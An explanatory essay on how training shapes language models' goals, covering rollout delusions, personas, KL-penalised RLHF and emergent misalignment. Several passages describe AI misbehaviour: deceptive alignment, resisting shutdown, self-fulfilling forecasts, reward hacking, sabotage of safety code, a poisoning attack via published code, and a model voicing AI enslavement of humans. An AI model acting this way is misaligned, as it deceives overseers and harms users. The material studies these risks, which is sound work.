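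The same can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, agrees when the customer corrects it to tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. In human text, a person who states what is on the menu has usually read it. A model that treats its own guess as that kind of statement has two conflicting pieces of evidence about the menu, when it should count only the customer's correction.

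Treating the model's own tokens as interventions would solve this, but it is hard to train a model to do so from recordings. The training would need an expert who knows the hidden facts and can say what to do after each choice the model makes, and a recording includes only what followed the expert's own choices. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the context includes plenty of outside information, since a chatbot with the menu in its prompt doesn't need to infer the menu from its own answers.

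### When a rollout isn't wrong

A deluded rollout may still be a perfect imitation. If the model in the box example writes both the choice and the result, half its stories will have the prize in box 1, half will have it in box 2, and every story will end with a prize, just as in the expert's records. More generally, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) explain in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* that a model that has perfectly learned the next-token probabilities reproduces the training distribution when it runs on its own output.

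The coin flips from the previous section show how this works over a longer rollout. If a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, the probability of another head after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). When the model writes the flips itself, the first is heads with a probability of 50%. If it is, the second is heads with a probability of 67%, and after three heads in a row the probability of another is 80%. Each rollout settles near some share of heads, and over many rollouts every share is equally common. If the training text consists of records of coins with every bias equally common, the rollouts have exactly the same distribution as the text.

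But suppose someone wants to know about a particular coin on the table. The flips the model made up give no information about that coin, so the 80% is a delusion. The rollout is wrong only because it now has to match a fact outside the text.

Many practical uses of language models are like this. Suppose a model continues a medical report that begins "The X-ray shows", without access to the X-ray. It may write "a fracture" about as often as real reports do and go on to recommend a cast, as a doctor who had seen a fracture would. The text is indistinguishable from a genuine report, but it isn't based on any information about the patient.

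Sampling at a low temperature also makes the model's output differ statistically from the training text. At temperature zero, a model that follows the coin rule and starts with heads will write heads forever. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and this kind of feedback may be part of the reason.

People can also react to the model's output, which the writers of its training text never did. Mohri and colleagues consider a player who chooses the best response to a model's prediction of the opponent's next move. If the opponent's moves come from the training distribution and the model has learned it perfectly, the player does on average at least as well as with any fixed move. But an opponent who anticipates the player's choices can make the same strategy do much worse. If the model can use the whole history of the game, the player can be protected by adding some randomness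 to the responses and making an arbitrarily small change to the model's distribution. This is not always possible if the model can use only a limited number of recent moves.

### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a game in which a chatbot is supposed to think of the object. They argue that, unlike a person, the chatbot will not settle on an object at the start. It generates each answer to fit the answers before it, and at the end it names an object that fits them all.

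Suppose a chatbot asked to think of a musical instrument in a guessing game would eventually name a violin in 40% of games, a trumpet in 30%, a drum in 20% and a harp in 10%. When asked whether the instrument has strings, it says yes with a probability of 50%. After a yes, it names the violin with a probability of 80% and the harp with a probability of 20%. The overall probability of a violin is still 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the guesser can't tell from a single game whether the chatbot chose an instrument at the start.

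The difference appears if the guesser has the program generate the final answer again. In games where the chatbot said yes to strings and the guesser then gave up, the second answer differs from the first 32% of the time. The network computes the same internal state each time it reads the same context, so if it had secretly chosen an instrument in that state, both answers would name it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses a shortened version of the game to show students that a chatbot isn't looking up its answers.

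Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot's character works in the same way. At each point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and every sampled token makes some more likely and others less likely. They call this distribution over characters a superposition of simulacra, though they don't claim that the network represents the characters internally. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) takes up this view and notes that a user with a suitable interface can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and follow a different branch.

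When a base model writes as an advice columnist, the columnist might turn out to be kind or harsh. If the first sentence happens to be "Oh, you poor thing", the next hundred will probably be kind, and a reader could predict them well by supposing that the columnist wants to comfort people. If the model had sampled a different first sentence, the columnist might have wanted to shame them. The prompt and parameters are the same in both cases, so they determine only a distribution over effective goals. Sampling selects one of these goals, and it stays stable because the model conditions each new token on the text so far.

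The user's text can have the same effect. In conversations with users in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened blackmail and claimed to be in love. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a chatbot starts from a short description of its character, which the growing conversation can extend or override. Scenes with rejected lovers are common in fiction, so if a conversation starts to resemble one, the model will probably continue it that way.

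A chatbot can avoid the problem in twenty questions by writing the object down where the user won't see it. Many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they answer, and if the object stays in the context, later answers can depend on it. They still choose the object by sampling, but they can do so before the first question.

### What an agent that valued prediction would do

If a model's output changes what it later reads, a model that cared about accurate prediction could do more than predict. janus points out that if somebody says a language model values predicting text correctly, we should expect the model to:

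- make text easier to predict, for example by writing predictable text or getting people to give it easier prompts;
- improve itself as a predictor when it has the chance;
- prevent people from shutting it down, because then it could no longer predict anything.

These are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same means. They also make it possible to test the claim that the model tries to predict the next token. That claim has almost no content if it means only that the model returns probabilities, but an agent that would rewrite its prompts to make them easier to predict would behave in a specific and unusual way.

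janus argues that pre-training rewards none of this behaviour. In the cross-entropy L = −Σ p(x) log q(x), summed here over whole documents x, the parameters affect the model's probabilities q but not the training distribution p, because the documents exist already. If the model's own behaviour influenced the documents, p would depend on the parameters as well, and the gradient (the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest) would have two parts:

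∇L = −Σ p(x) ∇log q(x) − Σ log q(x) ∇p(x)

The first part of the gradient trains the model to predict the text better, while the second trains it to produce text that is easier to predict. A model scored only on how well it predicted its own writing could reach a loss of zero by writing "a" forever. In pre-training the second part is zero, so the optimiser never strengthens a tendency to make text easier to predict.

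Training doesn't reward the other two behaviours either, for a similar reason. The optimiser improves the network at every step, but a network that would help with this doesn't get a better score. The loss on any document also doesn't depend on whether the network would resist a shutdown.

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) similarly argues that reward is not the optimization target in reinforcement learning. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system need not have reward as its goal. The same applies to log loss. A low loss on a page about Berlin strengthens the computations that predicted the page, which may be about Germany and news reports rather than loss.

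The two arguments support each other, but Turner's also limits what we can conclude from janus's. If a network's aims don't have to match what training rewards, a network might still seek easy text even though training doesn't reward seeking it. That aim would have to arise as a side effect of something else.

Seeing one of the three behaviours wouldn't prove that a model values prediction either. As Shanahan and colleagues note, science fiction contains many AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and a suitable prompt will lead a chatbot to play one. The chatbot would then resist shutdown because its character does. One could tell the explanations apart by changing the character. A model that values prediction should resist shutdown whether it is writing as a rogue computer or a contented gardener, and it should also try to get text that is easier to predict.

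### Preparing for later tokens

janus's argument concerns what a network writes. Inside the network, training does reward some preparation for the future. A transformer computes an internal state at each position in the text, and later positions can read the earlier states through a mechanism called attention. When the network predicts the fiftieth token badly, the optimiser therefore also adjusts the computations at the tenth token that the fiftieth relied on.

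In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways an early state could be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

Researchers measured how much pre-caching matters by training "myopic" models, in which training couldn't adjust the computations at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary models had an adjusted loss between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic models had losses from 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero would have given 1.26. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later positions when the task requires it.

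On ordinary text, preparing for later tokens, or pre-caching, mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 nats with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got most of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token using the internal states of a separate, normally trained model. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the normal model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02 nats. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

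A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so it may carry out a computation that is useful at some positions at others where it has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. It is another way for a network to compute things that don't help with the next token. They studied how a model trained on moves in the board game Othello came to represent squares that made no difference to the next legal move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. Finding information about the future inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it to help with later predictions.

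How much information a network carries about later tokens may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on artificial grammars, the internal states before the first output token carried information mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths through a graph, those states carried a lot of information about much later tokens. The first step of a path may be wrong if it is chosen without using the destination, while the next word of a sentence often depends on the grammar of the words near it.

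During pre-training, a network can prepare for later tokens but can't influence them, because the text is already written. A network that represents "rabbit" at the end of a line can score better by predicting the poet's rhyme, but it can't make the poet choose an easier one. In a rollout, the model writes the next line itself, so the same computation leads it to write towards "rabbit", as Anthropic's researchers observed. This behaviour is goal-directed in an ordinary sense, since the model selects words that lead to a chosen ending. But the goal is to finish the line as a poet would, and nothing in this result suggests that the model prefers endings that are easy to predict.

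### Predictions that change what they predict

The claim that the documents don't depend on the model holds for a single training run but becomes less accurate over several, because people publish text that models have written and developers train new models on the web. Jan Kulveit argues that this creates a feedback loop between models and published text. If a model finds a good way to explain a formula, its users may repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model will learn it from those.

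Suppose that 10% of web pages about a formula explain it with a seesaw, and a model trained on them uses the seesaw in 10% of its answers. Readers are twice as likely to republish an answer if it contains the seesaw. Suppose also that half of each new training set consists of republished answers from the latest model, and the other half consists of the original pages. The seesaw's share will rise to 14% in the next training set and 17% in the one after, and will level off at 25%. The rise comes entirely from the readers' choices, because each model reproduces the seesaw's share in its training text exactly.

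Kulveit thinks the loop will matter more as developers update models more often and give them access to the live web. He also thinks it may lead models to represent themselves as one of the causes of what they read, though he calls this speculative. He stresses that none of this requires a model to want anything. This kind of selection favours whatever spreads, which might be easy to predict but might also be surprising or outrageous, so it does little to reward accuracy. It can preserve mistakes, though. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on large amounts of its own text will only confirm its delusions.

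A model can influence outcomes more directly through self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is low, they leave their money in, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is high, they withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. A published forecast of either 5% or 99% would therefore be accurate. But the average log loss is 0.06 nats for the high forecast and 0.20 for the low one, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. An agent that cared only about its loss, and understood how depositors would react, would publish 99%, even though the bank would then almost certainly fail.

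Pre-training gives a model no reason to do this, since nobody read its predictions during training, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid it either. A model could publish 99% simply because most pages in its data that mention such forecasts are about banks that collapsed. The training loss doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts the model should give, so that depends on how the model generalises. If the developers later trained the model on how well its published forecasts turned out, the second part of the gradient would no longer be zero, and training could directly reward the forecast that ruins the bank.

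### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

So far, the goals in a rollout have mostly come from the people and characters a model imitates. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano lists five ways in which a language model could produce goal-directed behaviour:

| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The model continues the behaviour of an agent |
| Working back from outcomes | The model predicts which action would have led to a stated result |
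| Reasoning inside the network | Goal-directed computation improves prediction and then generalises in unexpected ways |
| Reinforcement learning | Developers fine-tune the model to achieve a goal |
| An outer program | A program has the model predict the consequences of many actions and picks one |

A base model can imitate a person without further training. Given a prompt that describes a travel agent booking a trip, it can write the agent's next steps, and a program can carry them out. Christiano saw little danger in this as long as the person being imitated is well-intentioned, and someone replying to him added that it wouldn't produce superhumanly clever plans either. But when a model continues its own output at length, the character that emerges may not be the one the developer had in mind. Shanahan and colleagues observe that whether a model is "really" acting for itself matters less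 if it can send emails while playing a role.

Imitated agents may also pursue their goals half-heartedly. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. We would expect this from models that imitate people, who rarely do their best at everything. But the models had all been through post-training, so other explanations are possible.

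To work back from an outcome, a user might write that a company was profitable in December because of something it did in January, and let the model fill in what it did. The Decision Transformer uses a similar method. Ortega and colleagues warn that working back from an outcome can also cause delusions. In the box example, if the prompt says that the player found the prize, the model will suggest either box and treat it as certain to hold the prize. People who tell a winner's story likewise tend to credit whatever the winner did, even buying a lottery ticket.

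A model can remain a predictor while an outer program makes the whole system pursue a goal. For example, the program can have the model predict the result of each of a hundred possible actions, score the predictions, and carry out the action with the best score. The goal is in the scoring rule, and the model need not represent it. Christiano considers three methods to be the classic sources of risk: this one, working back from outcomes, and reinforcement learning. His reason is that developers will want systems more capable than the people they imitate.

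Reasoning inside the network is the only way pre-training might create a new aim without anyone intending it. Christiano's argument starts from the fact that any predictor with limited resources must in effect decide what to compute and what to store for later. Fixed habits might be enough, but a sufficiently large network may do better by predicting the consequences of several options and choosing the best. Training would then favour networks that reason this way, and their reasoning might extend beyond the prediction task. The pre-caching results from Wu and colleagues show that networks can learn to store what they will need, but fixed habits could explain all of these results, so they don't show that networks compare options.

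The most worrying outcome of this route is deceptive alignment, where a network predicts well in order to protect a different aim. In their paper on learned optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the current training step, so that what later versions of it do affects whether the objective is met. It must be able to represent that training is selecting it, and by what criterion. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point. A network that meets these conditions has a reason to score well until then and to act on its own objective afterwards.

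As with the soap model, a low loss can't rule this out. Tests can't either if the network can recognise them, which is why Christiano finds this possibility especially worrying, though he considers it more speculative than the routes that developers choose on purpose. The argument from extra machinery, which counted against the soap model, also gives good reason to think deception is unlikely in pre-training alone, because working out that it is in training doesn't help a network predict Berlin news reports. The argument is weaker if the network already reasons about consequences because that helps it predict, since deception may then need little extra machinery.

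A deceptive network would also need some way to tell when training is over, and its own output could provide one. Pre-training contexts come from existing documents, so a long passage with the statistical patterns of this particular model is good evidence that somebody is using it. Such a cue could also affect a model that isn't deceptive. Christiano describes an attacker who publishes code files in which typical low-temperature model output comes just before a harmful exploit. Ordinary code rarely contains such output, so a model trained on the files could learn to continue it with an exploit. When someone later ran the model at a low temperature, its own output might trigger an exploit. He considers this problem much less important than the five routes, but it requires only imitation, and tests on human-written prompts could easily miss it.

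## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the objective

Post-training changes the text a model learns from and, in some stages, replaces the log loss with a reward. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides post-training into three parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which responses are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding.

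### The same loss on different text

For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations with good responses and continue training the model on them. The penalty is still the log loss, though developers usually count it only for the response tokens. If 70% of the example responses to complaints open with an apology, the model with the lowest loss opens with an apology 70% of the time when it responds to a complaint. The model now imitates the people who wrote the examples instead of people who write on the web.

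Fine-tuning can change the model's effective goal a lot even though the loss function stays the same. After fine-tuning, the layout of a chat is strong evidence that a helpful answer comes next. In the latent-source formula, the fine-tuning examples mainly change which source the model treats as likely in a conversation. Most of the knowledge attributed to that source still comes from pre-training.

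Fine-tuning can also cause the problems of imitation. If the person who wrote an example had information that the network lacks, the network learns to write as though it had that information, like the model that reported a fracture without being given the X-ray.

### A reward with a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model no longer has a fixed text to match. If reward were the only objective, the best model would always give the response with the highest reward.

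Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, let q₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, q(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖q₀)

The first term is the average reward. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given divergence from the starting model. To find the best q, define

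q*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q*(y)/q₀(y)] + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, the q₀ terms cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof for any positive β.

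Suppose a model answers a complaint brusquely with probability 0.9 and politely with probability 0.1. The brusque reply has a reward of 0 and the polite one 2. If β is 1, the brusque reply gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the polite one 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 0.55 for the brusque reply and 0.45 for the polite one.

| β | Weight of the brusque reply | Weight of the polite reply | Probabilities |
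|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.149 | 0.86 / 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.739 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.46 | 0.14 / 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 48.5 million | 0.00 / 1.00 |

The formula also shows how much of the old objective survives. For any two responses a and b,

log [q*(a)/q*(b)] = log [q₀(a)/q₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

The trained model's preference is the sum of the starting model's preference, which comes from imitation, and a term for the reward. In the example, imitation contributes log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the brusque reply, and the reward contributes 2/β in favour of the polite one, so the two balance when β is about 0.91. Knowing what text the model imitates is most useful for predicting it when β is much larger than this, and knowing what earns reward is more useful when β is much smaller.

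### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for q* as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and q* is the posterior.

A likelihood has to be a probability, so this reading needs rewards of zero or less. We can arrange this by subtracting 2 from both rewards, which changes nothing because Z shrinks by the same factor as the weights. The brusque reply now has a reward of −2 and the polite one a reward of 0. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.135 and 1. Imagine a judge who approves every polite reply and 13.5% of the brusque ones. If the starting model writes many replies and we keep only those the judge approves, the share of brusque replies among them is

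(0.9 × 0.135) / (0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.55

Penalised reinforcement learning is meant to produce this same result. Setting β to 0.5 is like requiring independent approval from two such judges.

On this reading, the ideal trained model is still a predictor. It predicts what the starting model would write, given that a judge has approved the result. The reward acts much like the "good" marker that other researchers put on training text, except that developers build the condition into the parameters, so users don't have to put it in the prompt.

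Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that maximising reward is not what makes the method work. They point out that language models degenerate when trained on reward without the penalty, while some methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their Bayesian account is incomplete. For example, it doesn't yet explain other researchers' finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

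The derivation also describes only the optimum, which a real network may not reach. Pre-training minimises the divergence from the text to the model, which is large when the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖q*), the divergence from the model to the target. This is large when the model writes things the target makes very unlikely, but increases much less when the model leaves out some of what the target includes. If the network can represent the target exactly, matching it minimises either divergence. If it can't, reinforcement learning may produce a model that gives only a few of the many good responses.

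### What the penalty protects

Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The model would suggest the same name every time it was asked to name a cat. Researchers who trained models to maximise reward have seen their output become less fluent and less varied in translation, summarisation, storytelling and code.

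The collapse also removes information about uncertainty. If raters always prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a model trained only on their preferences should give Canberra a probability of 100%, which is fine for that question. But if raters also prefer a confident guess when the model doesn't know the answer, the model will lose the calibration it had after pre-training.

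The penalty also protects against errors in the reward. Reward models only approximate what people want, so a language model can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task well.

A third possible response to the complaint is a string of nonsense that the starting model would write once in a billion replies. If the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10, its probability after training is about 0.001% with β at 1, 7% with β at 0.5, and above 99.99% with β at 0.25. The penalty can suppress flawed responses of this kind because they are very unlikely in human text, but it does little against flattery, which people write often.

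Training can also keep a model close to where it started without a penalty in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues, in their work on conditioning predictive models, report that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a certain size. At the same divergence, models trained with the penalty get higher scores from the reward model than models trained without it, but are no better by the true measure of quality. The standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how far a model moves at each step.

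Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually does without a reward model. Instead, as the RLHF Book explains, a scoring function gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. With a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal model produces only the starting model's correct answers, in their original proportions. With no penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, even if nobody could read the reasoning that led to them.

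Restricting a model to responses that it originally gave with total probability ε produces a model whose KL divergence from the original is log(1/ε). This is 2.3 nats for a problem that the original model solved one time in ten, and 46 nats for a problem that takes 20 steps in a row, each of which it got right one time in ten. In the 20-step case, the restricted model is still formally a conditional prediction, but the original model's output almost never met the condition. We could predict little about what such a model will do by saying that it imitates its sources.

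### What sort of character would write this?

Developers apply the reward and penalty to a limited set of prompts, so the formula doesn't determine how a model trained to answer complaints politely will answer a question about chess. The Berlin dateline example showed the same problem with continuations instead of rewards.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes in a chat. Before post-training, the model in effect has many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example counts as evidence, raising the probability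 of hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response and lowering that of the others.

This leads to a rule for predicting how training will generalise. If developers train a model to give output y to input x, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x, in other situations too. Korbak and colleagues also describe training as an update on evidence, but their update is about which responses to give. Here the update is about who is speaking, so it can affect answers to prompts unrelated to the training examples.

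Marks and colleagues credit the ideas to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI system does, that the Assistant is the same in every context, or that post-training teaches nothing new. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it.

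### From insecure code to hostility

Much of the case for the persona selection model comes from a result that surprised many researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose responses contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. When they then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some, for example, asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

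In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain why the original model did. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the examples imply about the person writing the code. Someone who slips a vulnerability into another person's program without saying so may be malicious or subversive, while someone who provides one for a class is following instructions.

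In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Again, a person who used those names would be more likely to give such answers.

Critics object that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if GPT-4o had remained friendly after the training, supporters could have said it had inferred that the programmer was well-meaning but unskilled. Supporters reply that the examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the responses often fill in only a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. They add that the theory only has to explain why malicious answers become more common, not why they become the norm.

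A calculation shows why it matters that the examples are consistent. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and put a vulnerability in 90% of their answers, while the other 99% are careless and put one in 30% of theirs.

| Insecure answers in a row | Probability that the programmer is malicious |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

The critics are right that a single insecure answer probably came from a careless person, but an unbroken run of them is stronger evidence of malice. After thousands of examples, a network that updated exactly by Bayes' rule would have assigned malice a probability close to 1, yet GPT-4o was hostile in only a fifth of its answers. The two figures don't conflict, because a malicious character may not show it in every answer. Still, Bayes' rule predicted at most the direction of the change, and people worked out the explanation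 after seeing the result. A correct prediction made in advance would be better evidence.

Research on the networks' internals gives some independent support. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active when the model was emergently misaligned. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened this "toxic persona" feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so fine-tuning seems to have used a kind of character that the network could already represent.

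*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) also suggests that the starting model matters. The researchers recorded models' internal activity as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and from this alone could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked with activity from the pre-trained model as well as from the assistant made from it. They also varied the learning schedule in one experiment, but found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and stayed better aligned overall. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning brings out something from pre-training, but they don't show that it is a character, because we would expect the same results on any account in which the starting network shapes generalisation.

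### Asking for the bad behaviour

The control experiment suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. If developers can't remove a bad behaviour from the training data, they can change the prompts to ask for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play rather than for bullying.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) that told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models were not broadly misaligned when tested without that prompt, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

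The misalignment hadn't gone away, however. Tan and colleagues could easily bring it back with a prompt such as "You are evil". The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree. The effect of the second is harder to explain with the persona selection model, since a character told to write secure code has no obvious reason to be hostile. The network may simply have associated the behaviour with prompts about writing code.

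Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether inoculation can remove one trait and keep another. In one experiment, the training favoured responses that were both playful and brief, but the researchers wanted only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it would have otherwise, and almost none of the brevity. The method didn't always separate the traits this well, and it sometimes pushed a trait in the opposite direction.

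Wichers and colleagues could predict the effect of an inoculation prompt from how strongly it brought out the trait before training. This suggests an explanation that doesn't involve characters. If the prompt already makes the model write briefly, training need not change the parameters much to make brief responses likely. This explanation and the persona explanation predict the same results for most experiments, but they could differ if a prompt excused a behaviour without making it more common. The persona explanation implies that such a prompt should still prevent the trait from spreading, because it changes what the behaviour implies about the Assistant.

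### What the training text says about AI

The Assistant is an AI system, so a model that draws on pre-training to portray it may draw on stories about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. The example is good evidence that the goal came from pre-training, but it doesn't show that the Assistant usually has a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that there was one.

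Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed in how much it discussed AI systems and how it described them. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding more documents about AI behaving well lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

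This is stronger evidence than the paperclips, because the researchers chose the models' training text and compared the results. It supports the claim that pre-training supplies the starting hypotheses about the Assistant, and suggests that developers could improve those hypotheses by writing better examples. But the models were small by current standards, and companies do much more post-training on their own models, which might weaken the effect further.

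### Cheating during reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, looked for the same effect when reward alone drives the learning. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it appears to have succeeded. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

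When the model learned to cheat on tests, its behaviour also got worse in unrelated situations. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Later, ordinary safety training in chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The persona selection model's rule gives a plausible account of this. Someone who fakes test results is more likely than other people to be dishonest elsewhere. Inoculation worked here too. When the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. A reward therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on a model's effective goal. The same reward for the same trick had different effects depending on what the prompt implied about using it. (As Turner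 argued, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those depended on the prompt.)

The model first received descriptions of the tricks, which helped ensure that it would find them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often a model would discover such hacks on its own.

### Masks and operating systems

If the Assistant explained everything an AI system does, developers could concentrate on giving the Assistant good traits. Marks and colleagues describe several views on whether it does explain everything.

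On the "operating system" view, which is close to janus's idea of a simulator, the network runs the Assistant character much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the character. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an H. P. Lovecraft monster, the network itself is an agent with possibly alien goals. It plays the Assistant because this is useful, and could stop.

The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, a character who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. The model normally writes as Alice, and developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob tells the truth and Alice never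 gets the question, so examining the characters for dishonesty would not reveal that the system as a whole deceives its users.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the characters to explain most of the behaviour. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. The second is that pre-training has already produced mechanisms for portraying agents with all sorts of goals, and training can reuse these more easily than it can build a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they also cite evidence that post-training can teach new abilities, such as small models that learned to solve difficult chess puzzles. Goal-directed behaviour also doesn't need a persona, since systems trained by reinforcement learning from random parameters have reached superhuman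 strength at chess and Go with no human examples.

The text a trained model writes outside a chat gives mixed evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it continued the request as part of a data file, as a base model might. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, in which an agent hides behind the Assistant, because such an agent would have no obvious reason to write a data file.

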